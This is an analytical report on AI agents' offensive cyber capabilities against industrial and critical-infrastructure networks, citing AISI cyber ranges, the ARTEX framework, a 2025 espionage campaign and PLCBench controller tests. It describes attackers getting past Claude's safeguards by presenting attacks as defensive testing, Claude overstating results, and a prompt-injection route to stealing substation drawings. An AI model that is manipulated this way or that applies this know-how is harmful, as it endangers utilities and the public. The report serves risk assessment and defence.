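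Steps that an agent cannot retry are a greater obstacle to completing a plan than steps it can. Suppose a plan has 95 steps that the agent can retry once and 5 that it cannot retry, such as commands to a running process. If the agent is 99% accurate on each attempt at the first group and 90% accurate on the second, it completes the plan 58% of the time. Almost all the failures come from the five steps it cannot retry, so making it better at the other 95 would hardly help.

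For irreversible steps, the 99% horizon is more relevant than the 50% one, but even a 99% horizon of a few minutes does not rule out an attack. The irreversible part of a long plan may be a short final stage, and a command takes seconds to send. Predicting what the command will do is harder, and performance on software tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do it. A person directing the agent can reduce the risk of a mistake by having it stop before each irreversible step, then checking its reasoning and consulting someone who knows the equipment. An agent working alone has to identify the irreversible steps itself, and it may learn that a step was irreversible only after taking it.

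## Attacks on computer networks, simulated and real

An agent breaking into a computer network can usually retry a failed step, at least until somebody notices. AISI has measured how far agents get on steadily harder simulated networks that nobody is monitoring. Criminals and spies have also used agents against real organisations, which may be monitoring their networks, though people still chose the targets.

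### From single puzzles to whole networks

AISI at first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to recover hidden text. In the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model solved an expert-level challenge until April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

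AISI also uses narrow tasks of this kind to calculate a time horizon for hacking, with the bar at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, close to the rate that METR's results imply for software work. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by almost three and the faster one by almost six. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

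Nobody can say exactly how wide, because the test had become too easy for the models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.) Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The doubling time therefore describes progress up to early 2026 fairly well but is a poor guide to the pace since. The human times are also rough, because experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks and AISI relies on estimates for the rest.

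AISI started building its own cyber ranges because capture-the-flag puzzles are simpler than real attacks and rarely include defenders who monitor the network (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025).

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network. AISI built in a weak route for it to find, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

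In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the seven failed attempts ended after about 18 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

A small gain in reliability can double the success rate on a task this long. If every step is equally difficult, a model has to get 96.3% of steps right to complete 32 in a row 30% of the time, and 98.4% to complete them 60% of the time. Chance may also explain part of the improvement, since AISI made only ten attempts with each version. The models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised their scores.

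AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, so it is more relevant to physical damage. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that this gave little information about how well the model could attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

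At least one model can therefore complete an attack on a simulated industrial network. But AISI again supplied the initial access, planted a weakness and left out the defenders. Three successes by one model are also weak evidence about real industrial sites, because equipment varies so much from site to site.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which used a separate set of ranges, found leading AI systems less dependable. They completed some realistic attacks and sometimes altered their attack programs to get past the defences on individual computers, but they overlooked less obvious ways in, and their results varied greatly between runs. They also struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in, and left warning signs when the network had defences. The study predates OpenAI's Astra models, which were much more consistent on AISI's next range.

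### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a US security company. Despite its name, it simulates an IT network rather than a power plant. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its corporate, research and management sections are administered separately. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the computers. This time, AISI did not deliberately include a vulnerable route. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target.

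The agents had to obtain the scrambled password stored for the research section's chief administrator account, which would give an intruder control of that section's Windows computers. AISI gave the agents only this objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

The UK's AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range between 10 and 13 November, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The model reached the target in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more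 time or different instructions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

| Range | What it simulates | Where the agent starts | Defences | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network | Inside | No active defenders | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs in April, 6 of 10 in May; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
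| Cooling Tower | Industrial systems and ordinary IT | Inside | No active defenders | Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 runs in May |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | Without a login, but able to reach internal services because of a setup error | Automatic security software, no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Marcus's complaint that a 50% success rate is a low bar hardly applies here. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is above about 78%. The cost would not deter many attackers either, since 100 runs at the median price come to about $17,000. But some coverage misleadingly compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model needed five hours to pass the test,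 while AISI needed five months to build it. The comparison is therefore not between AI attackers and human ones.

The way the Astra models solved Zero Energy is better evidence of planning than the scores alone. A model may solve a range with a planted weakness by recognising something familiar. Zero Energy had no planted weakness and no list of permitted actions like Blocksworld's, so the models had to work out for themselves what was possible. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes them finding attack paths that nobody had deliberately put there. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's judgment that the models meet the Critical threshold, particularly the condition about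 planning a whole attack from a high-level goal.

A separate evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less favourable. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against any that were fully hardened. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection was 52%, almost the same as the older model's 51%. Yet it solved Zero Energy in every run it finished. Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently, and several features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than its design suggests.

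### An easier target than AISI intended

The most important of these was a mistake in a router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. They had no login details, but they could skip breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise", in a statement quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The next version of Zero Energy will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also begin with access, so none of the three ranges has yet measured how well a model gains initial access from outside.

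AISI disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. The simulated network's defences were also incomplete. Its security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated the warnings. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

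The models needed only one administrator's password to meet the goal. They did not have to stay hidden, keep their access for weeks or damage anything.

Zero Energy also differs from a typical company in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. An attacker has less to search but also fewer openings, since many real break-ins begin with a careless employee or an old server. Internet access might have helped the models, but they had none, and providing it would have carried risks. In July, agents in another AISI test had acted against real people and organisations online, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

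Still, AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better program around the model, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Because the Astra models solved the range in every completed run, the test also can't show how difficult a network they could handle. AISI thinks their abilities probably go beyond what it saw, because they carried out original research.

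"Floor" describes the models' skill well but not their chances against a real company, because an attacker who starts outside the network or faces an alert security team could do worse than the Astra models did in the test.

Speed greatly affects those chances. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would get through about 1% of the time. One lasting 15.4 hours would get through about 20% of the time, and one lasting 5 hours 18 minutes about 57%. The 10% is invented, and a model that tried to stay hidden might have to work more slowly. But a faster model is more likely to finish before it is shut out, even if it is no better at evading defenders, and Irregular and AISI found roughly that combination.

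In March the NCSC said that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In December Haigh still expected AI attacks to be detectable but warned that this helps only if defenders react in time, Diario TI reported. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

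### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first well-documented case of an AI agent doing most of the work in a real intrusion. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. The group got into only a few of them.

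Claude's safeguards should have prevented this, but the operators bypassed them by building a program around the agent and falsely presenting the work to the model as defensive security testing, as *Sovereign by necessity?* describes. Attackers can therefore sometimes get a safeguarded model to carry out the kinds of attacks that AISI tests on its ranges with safeguards disabled, at least until the developer notices and closes their accounts.

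Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. People were still in charge. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided what data to take. Claude also sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its results. An agent working alone would have had to catch those errors itself. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its estimates.

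### ARTEX

A year later, attackers could use a ready-made program of this kind instead of building their own. The FBI warned about one, ARTEX, in November 2026. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had published it in July as a free tool for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's network with permission and report its weaknesses. According to Microsoft, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, a person defines the targets and a goals model breaks the job into objectives that ARTEX can verify. Planner and worker agents then choose and carry out the steps, using what they learn about the network, and a reporter agent tells the operator what they found and how to reproduce it.

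This is subgoal decomposition, as in the example of the broken website. By design, at least, the operator does less of the work than in the 2025 campaign, because they can set the targets at the start and read the results at the end. Microsoft found only familiar tools in ARTEX and no new attack techniques. Attackers mainly gain speed and the ability to attack many targets at once.

The gains in speed and scale look large. The Vanguard USA reports that attackers in some of the intrusions in the FBI's alert went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise could attack several targets at once. The security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. By late November, Microsoft had seen at least four Chinese and two North Korean groups using the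 program, and the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants.

These attackers mostly used cheap models rather than the most capable ones, yet their fastest intrusions took less time than any of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, most likely because their targets were much easier. An attacker who scans thousands of networks can ignore the well-defended ones. CrowdStrike's figure counts successes, so without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate to compare with AISI's. However, the real attackers had to find their own way in from outside, so these cases provide evidence about that step, which the ranges do not.

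One break-in can also give attackers access to many organisations. ARTEX users who compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup gained access to more than 2,250 client accounts. Breaking into a supplier that manages computers for many small utilities would similarly give access to those utilities' computers. Amazon found an operation that stole companies' access keys for paid AI models and used them to run agents that searched for more keys, at the victims' expense.

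The number of AI-assisted attacks is probably rising. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Publicity about ARTEX may have prompted some of those reports, since victims are more likely to recognise and report such attacks once they have heard of them.

ARTEX could also become more capable with little extra work, because its users can connect it to a better model as soon as one is available. *Sovereign by necessity?* concluded in August that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network autonomously was no longer confined to a few closed models. Help Net Security reported that Haigh expected open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

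The FBI's alert reports no damage to equipment at the energy companies that attackers targeted. ARTEX comes with tools for exploring networks and attacking websites and web applications. Operators can add other tools, but an attacker who wanted to damage a plant would have to supply the ones for its controllers and learn what the equipment does.

A break-in at an energy company's office could still help with that, because office computers may hold drawings of the plant or passwords for remote access to it. It is unclear from the alert whether any ARTEX user has got that far, since victims can take months to discover an intruder and may not publicise what they find. Other AI-assisted attacks show clearer signs of interest in control equipment, such as the attempts to develop tools for Siemens controllers that US agencies described in August and an intrusion at a Mexican water utility.

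## What AI systems are connected to

Operators can give an AI system control of industrial equipment, which an intruder would have to steal. The access they grant limits how much harm the system could do by failing in its job or exceeding its instructions. Operators also leave access open by mistake, for example by connecting a controller to the internet without a password. This helps anyone who attacks from outside, whether a person or an AI agent.

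In the best-documented deployments, language models read data and advise people, while older and narrower AI systems open valves and set temperatures. Operators have therefore mostly not given control of machinery to the systems that could plan a long attack. Outsiders can only partly verify this, because few companies publish what their AI systems are allowed to change.

### Four levels of granted access

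The water tank in the first section had a pump that starts when the level falls below two metres and stops at four. An operator could give an AI system any of four levels of access to it:

- **Reading data.** The system sees the water level and the pump's repair history but can't change anything.
- **Advising a person.** It suggests filling the tank before a hot weekend, and an operator decides.
- **Acting within fixed limits.** It chooses the stopping level itself, but only between three and four metres.
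- **General permission.** It is an agent that can choose any level, rewrite the PLC's program or turn off an alarm.

These levels are less distinct in practice. Advice is safer than control only if the operator considers each recommendation. Someone who approves hundreds of recommendations in a shift may stop considering them, as the hurried approval of some of Lavender's targets suggests.

How much protection a fixed limit gives depends on which device enforces it. If the PLC rejects any command to fill the tank above four metres, the AI system can't overfill it, however badly the system fails. If the limit is a setting in the AI system's own software, an intruder who takes over that software can remove it.

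### AI systems that control equipment

The examples below come from operators' and suppliers' own accounts, so they probably favour successful projects.

| Operator and use | Date | Kind of AI | What it can change | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric, Diablo Canyon nuclear plant: document search | Announced 2024 | Language model | Nothing | Reading |
| California's grid operator: review of maintenance requests | Pilot 2025, in use 2026 | Language-model agents | Nothing on the grid | Advising |
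| Vistra, US power stations: fuel efficiency | By 2022 | Neural network | Nothing directly; staff adjust the plant | Advising |
| Google: data-centre cooling | 2018 | Neural networks | Cooling settings | Fixed limits |
| ENEOS Materials, Japanese chemical plant: distillation | Trial 2022, permanent 2023 | Reinforcement learning | Valves | Fixed limits |
| K-water, Hwaseong water treatment plant, South Korea | By 2024 | Machine learning | Treatment settings, including chemical doses | Fixed limits |
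| Waymo: driverless taxis | Open to the public since 2020 | Purpose-built driving software | Steering, brakes and speed | Fixed limits |

Google's data centre cooling is an example of an operator cautiously giving an AI system direct control. In 2016 the system only made recommendations, which staff carried out. By 2018 Google let it act directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient one that met the safety rules. It discarded actions whose results it could not predict confidently. The data centre's ordinary control system then checked each instruction again before carrying it out, and staff could take back control at any time.

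At the Japanese plant, a program from the engineering company Yokogawa ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days in early 2022. Staff had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the process well enough. The program learned by trial and error to keep the product within specification while using less heat.

These controllers have direct access to machinery but very narrow abilities. They turn sensor readings into a few numbers, such as a valve position, and cannot read a manual, write a program or look for another company's network. A bad output could still cause an accident, but the controllers cannot plan an attack. Their direct access therefore isn't evidence that language models can reach machinery.

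Pipeline operators mostly use AI for less direct work, such as comparing the flow entering a pipeline with the flow leaving it to warn a control room of a possible leak. Here, too, machine learning refines work that simpler programs already did. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators have started using AI to isolate faults, but ordinary protective equipment has done that automatically for decades.

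AI systems can cause problems in combination even if each one stays within its limits. In thousands of simulations of a power grid, RAND researchers found that the whole grid's performance began to decline as more grid operators used AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected ones. This was only a simulation, but checking each AI system separately would not have revealed the problem.

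RAND also studied AI that adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings or moves household electricity use to cheaper hours. A company that could switch one kilowatt in each of a million homes would control about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A software fault or an intruder at the company might then affect the grid without involving a power station.

### Language-model agents in grid operations

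In July 2025, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, was testing AI to help review owners' plans to take generators or power lines out of service for repairs. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state* relayed a report that month that California would "manage power outages with AI", which is easy to misread because grid engineers also call these planned shutdowns "outages".

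*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that by 2026 the tool was in daily use at CAISO's reliability centre, which covers much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new outage requests a day. One agent examines the next day's requests overnight and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about procedures and cites the relevant documents, and a third monitors critical outages and warns of new problems. The nightly review takes less than eight minutes. People make the final decisions and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

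Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the tool, so he is not a neutral judge of its quality. His account of what the tool is authorized to do is more credible, since a seller has little reason to understate its product's abilities. The agents can still affect the physical grid. If they wrongly describe a risky combination of repairs as safe and the reviewer misses the error, the grid may have too little spare capacity the next day.

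Other projects also leave decisions to people. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services to prepare studies of how new power plants would affect its grid. Amazon says this has cut about two weeks of data preparation to hours. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that ordinary simulation software still does the calculations and engineers make the decisions. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) designed a research assistant, eGridGPT, for control rooms where operators may face 1,000 alarms an hour. According to NLR (2025), it gives recommendations that operators still have to act on.

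Developers are working to give AI systems more authority over the power grid. Energy Central wrote that California's tool might eventually trigger decisions about rerouting power as they arise. One of the tool's developers expects to have "hundreds of agents available in this infrastructure", according to Latitude Media. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects, including a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is also trying out AI advice for emergencies such as wildfires and cyberattacks, but in a test centre, AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reported.

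Khuhro reports that researchers at that laboratory have found that language models make up categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. The researchers therefore propose that agents check a recommended action by running conventional power-flow programs. This resembles Kambhampati's proposal to have a separate program test a model's plan. It should work better on a grid than in most plants, because engineers already have good mathematical models of the grid.

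Language models can also affect equipment by helping to write the code that engineers load onto it. Since 2024, Siemens has sold an assistant that helps write programs for its controllers. The model isn't connected to the finished machine, but a mistake in its code could end up in the controller if the engineer doesn't find it.

None of these projects gives a language-model agent general permission to change a plant's settings, but some companies may have done so, either deliberately or by giving an agent an account with broad permissions. The agent that destroyed an industrial controller in the case reported at Black Hat must have had enough access to do so.

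### How common AI is in plants

Surveys suggest many companies want to use AI but fewer have made much progress with it. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewable energy, 96% called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it. The trade magazine POWER reported these figures without naming who conducted or paid for the survey. "AI" in such surveys can include a chatbot that tells customers when their power will return, so the 96% figure has almost no bearing on whether AI systems have access to machinery.

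The SANS survey is more useful because it covered control systems, and it found that about a quarter of the AI systems in use could write to them. But that figure counts language models together with older controllers, and systems allowed to adjust one temperature together with systems allowed to change anything. Security staff who already worry about AI may also be more likely to answer such a survey.

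The respondents who did not know whether their AI systems could send commands to the plant may be the more worrying group. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility with this problem can't be sure that a system meant only to give advice has done nothing else.

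### Guidance and rules

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

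Much of the agencies' advice is about keeping an AI system from becoming a route into the plant. They prefer designs in which the plant sends the AI only the data it needs and gives it no lasting connection back. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need the internet to work, so the agencies tell buyers to ask whether the AI can run on site and whether they can turn it off. If an AI system helps control a process, the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation when the AI fails.

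This advice is sensible, and an operator that followed it would probably avoid the worst accidents, but it is voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office systems, so a plant owner has few standards to test a product against.

New York's utility regulator has gone further, though it has only required disclosure. On 17 September 2026 it ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year and gave them 60 days to file the first reports, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The reports must cover what types of AI the utilities use and how they use them. Officials called the possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems a new category of risk, and Walton (2026) reported their concern about critical infrastructure in *New York audits utility AI use,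 cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The regulator will use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel asked the state's regulator for a similar review, including details of each AI system and how much human oversight it has. Tong said utilities there were certainly using AI, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). If even a state's attorney general lacks an inventory, readers should be cautious about outside claims of how much AI controls, whether alarming or reassuring.

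Nuclear regulation makes a sudden handover to AI unlikely. A US plant would almost certainly need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to put AI in charge of a reactor's safety systems. Much of the existing guidance is also written for plants run by people. For example, it covers manual tests and clean air in the control room. If a plant ran without staff, the guidance on air might have to shift towards protecting equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC was still gathering views in autumn 2026, when it announced its seventh workshop on AI (NRC, 2026).

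Water utilities face less pressure to improve their cybersecurity. Sabin reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require them to take basic cybersecurity measures under President Biden, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The same measures would help keep out attackers who use AI, although the policy was not about AI.

### Control devices on the open internet

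Attackers do not need an operator to install AI if the equipment is already reachable over the internet. Censys, a security company that scans the internet for connected devices, found an average of about 134,000 industrial control systems in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024. More than 40,000 were in the United States (Censys, *2026 State of the Internet*, 2026).

Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, gives a higher figure of around 180,000 internet addresses a month during 2025. He works for Bitsight, another security company, and looked for devices that used any of 15 protocols that industrial machines use to exchange data and commands. Modbus, the most common in industry, and Niagara Fox, which is used to run large buildings, accounted for about half.

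Both companies sell security services. These totals are rough because device addresses change often and researchers set up decoys that look like real controllers to study attackers. In an older comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center, Censys detected 54,770 devices using Modbus, while another scanning service, Shadowserver, detected about 6,300. Counts also differed for the single make of controller that attackers targeted at US water utilities in July 2026 (Cheek, 2026, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*).

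The total number of exposed devices is also a poor measure of danger. An exposed device may run the heating in an office block or trip a circuit breaker in a substation, and some require a login. Attackers need only the dangerous and badly protected devices, but nobody has published a reliable count of those.

Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* examined four types of equipment that had interested Iranian attackers and found that the number exposed fell for all four, by 2.8% to 30.9%, between June 2025 and March 2026. Warnings may have helped with those products, while new connections elsewhere kept the worldwide total up.

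### Passwords, modems and separation

Many industrial protocols were designed when only trusted machines could reach a controller. Modbus has no built-in security, so a device that can reach a controller over the network can usually read its data and change its settings. Secure versions of most protocols exist, but Umbelino reports that few plants use them. The equipment can stay in service for 20 or 30 years, and engineers are reluctant to change something that works.

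Password protection is often weak or missing. An Iranian group broke into one make of controller by using its default passwords, according to Umbelino, and he found thousands of fuel-tank monitors online, most of which required no login. An attacker needs neither AI nor much skill to get into such devices, but AI could help by working out what thousands of unfamiliar devices do and which are worth attacking.

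Remote connections explain much of the exposure. About 70% of the systems Censys found were on consumer or mobile networks, which is consistent with equipment that has no other connection, in places such as pump houses, substations and remote wells. After the attacks on US water utilities in July, CISA warned that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed modems that nobody recorded. A firewall between the office and the plant doesn't protect a controller if a modem connects it directly to the internet. When researchers find such a device, they may be able to identify only the telephone company, so the owner may never get a warning.

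It is harder to establish how often plant networks are properly separated from office networks, because this cannot be measured by scanning from outside. The best figures come from companies that inspect plants. Dragos found poor separation in 77% of its customer assessments in 2021 and 50% in 2022. These figures are old, and Dragos's customers are not a random sample. They may be more careful than most, or may have called Dragos because they already suspected a problem. Even so, a forecast that assumes the two networks are reliably separated is too optimistic for many sites.

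### Agents in the office and at suppliers

An agent that isn't connected to machinery can still help an attacker reach that machinery. The agent may have access to engineering files, and an attacker who takes control of it could ask it for network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of operating sequences instead of searching the network for them. CISA and its partners warn that these documents remain valuable to attackers for years.

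An attacker can take control of an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, if an agent at a utility reads maintenance requests from outside contractors, an attacker could send a request with hidden instructions to attach a substation's drawings to the reply. If the agent obeys, the attacker obtains the drawings without stealing a password. The utility could prevent this by having a person approve outgoing messages or by giving the agent an account without access to drawings. The agencies recommend logging an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can trace such an incident afterwards.

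The software around the models can also be reachable from the internet. Censys (2026) reports rapid growth in such AI infrastructure, though presumably little of it belongs to utilities and much of it may be harmless test systems.

Equipment makers often have remote access to their customers' equipment for repairs, and the same contractor may set up dozens of sites in the same way. Umbelino points out that a mistake at one site is therefore likely to recur at the others. If an AI agent at such a contractor can use the contractor's remote-access accounts, it may have more direct access to a customer's pumps than any AI system the customer has installed.

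### From an agent to a valve

The number of steps between an AI system and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, depends mainly on where in a plant's networks the system starts. CISA and its partners use the Purdue model, a standard diagram of these networks. It puts actuators and sensors at level 0, PLCs at level 1, local control-room software at level 2, systems that supervise the whole site at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5 and older machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3.

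| Starting point | Steps before an actuator moves |
|---|---|
| Language-model agent in an office, working on copied plant data | About four: gain access beyond its own account; cross into the plant network; reach the control-room or engineering software; send a command the PLC accepts |
| Language model that advises a control room | One: an operator follows bad advice |
| Purpose-built controller, such as Google's cooling system | None within its limits |
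| Attacker who has found an exposed PLC that needs no password | One: send a command the PLC accepts |

A typical deployed agent is therefore about four steps from an actuator, and its operator did not intend it to take any of them. If the plant sends its data out through a device that physically allows traffic in only one direction, the agent cannot send commands over that link and would have to find another way in, such as a forgotten modem.

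However, one stolen maintenance login might complete the first three of these four steps at once by taking an intruder from the office straight to the software that programs the PLCs.

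## From network access to machinery: tests on industrial controllers

An intruder who has reached a controller still has to make it do something harmful. The controller may accept a command that has no effect on the process, or its own program may undo the change a moment later. LeCun's doubts about how well language models understand the physical world apply mainly here, because an agent can't see the pump or heater and has to work out how the values in the controller's memory affect it.

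Several groups tested whether AI agents could attack industrial controllers in 2026. The most informative test came from researchers at universities in China and Britain, who used real controllers and recorded where each attempt failed. Security companies ran more dramatic demonstrations, but their results are harder to interpret, and the companies sell protection against the attacks they demonstrated.

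### PLCBench

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., August 2026) tested whether an agent that can already reach a programmable logic controller (PLC) over a network can use it to cause sustained harm to a physical process. It used four real commercial controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, but simulated the four processes, which involved tanks and heaters, so no equipment could break. Ten times a second, the simulation sent sensor readings to the controller, received its commands and calculated what the tank or heater would do next.

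The researchers gave the agent the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a few readings from the process. They did not tell it which protocol the controller used, what program it was running, or which memory location controlled which pump. The agent had a command line and publicly available software, and could take up to 100 actions in an hour. Five models each tried every combination of controller and process three times, for 240 runs in all.

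Before the test, the researchers left each combination running for an hour to confirm that nothing harmful happened by itself. They then used a script written with full knowledge of the set-up to confirm that the goal was achievable. They scored the runs from records of the network traffic and the simulated process, and ignored what the agents said they had done. This was a sensible precaution, since Claude had claimed successes during the 2025 espionage campaign that it had not achieved.

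| Stage | Runs that reached it, of 240 | Share of runs from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 80% |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 74% |
| Wrote a value to the controller | 141 | 99% |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 | 97% |
| Kept the process disturbed for 5 seconds | 115 | 84% |
| Sustained the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

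The overall success rate was 31%. Of the 165 failed runs, 98 ended before the agent had read any data, five ended after it had read data but before it had changed a relevant value, and 62 ended after it had changed one. An agent that could read from a controller could almost always write to it as well, partly because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes, though many real controllers are equally open.

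### Learning to communicate with the controller

How often agents got past the first barrier depended heavily on the controller. They read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider in 58, but from the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi in only 12 each. They always found the Beckhoff's service but usually failed to establish a working connection, while most never found the Mitsubishi's service. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got data from either the Beckhoff or the Mitsubishi.

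The researchers also ran the four processes on a software controller that used a widely known protocol. In all 60 runs, the agent got as far as changing a relevant value. Zhou and colleagues therefore think an unfamiliar interface slows current agents, but they warn plants not to rely on it as a defence. They can't say exactly what made the two harder controllers difficult, because the four controllers differed from one another in several ways.

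Getting past this barrier more easily did not help the agents with the process itself. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, 50% on the software controller and 55% on the real controllers went on to sustain the harmful condition.

### Controlling the process

The second barrier was keeping the process in a harmful state while the controller's program acted to restore normal conditions. The agent's success depended on how many things it had to control at once.

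| Simulated process | Harmful condition | Runs that changed a relevant value | Runs that sustained the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | More than 85% full | 34 | 25 |
| Heater | Above 130°C | 36 | 20 |
| Heated tank | More than 85% full and above 60°C | 34 | 19 |
| Four linked tanks | One tank more than 85% full while another stays between 45% and 60% | 33 | 11 |

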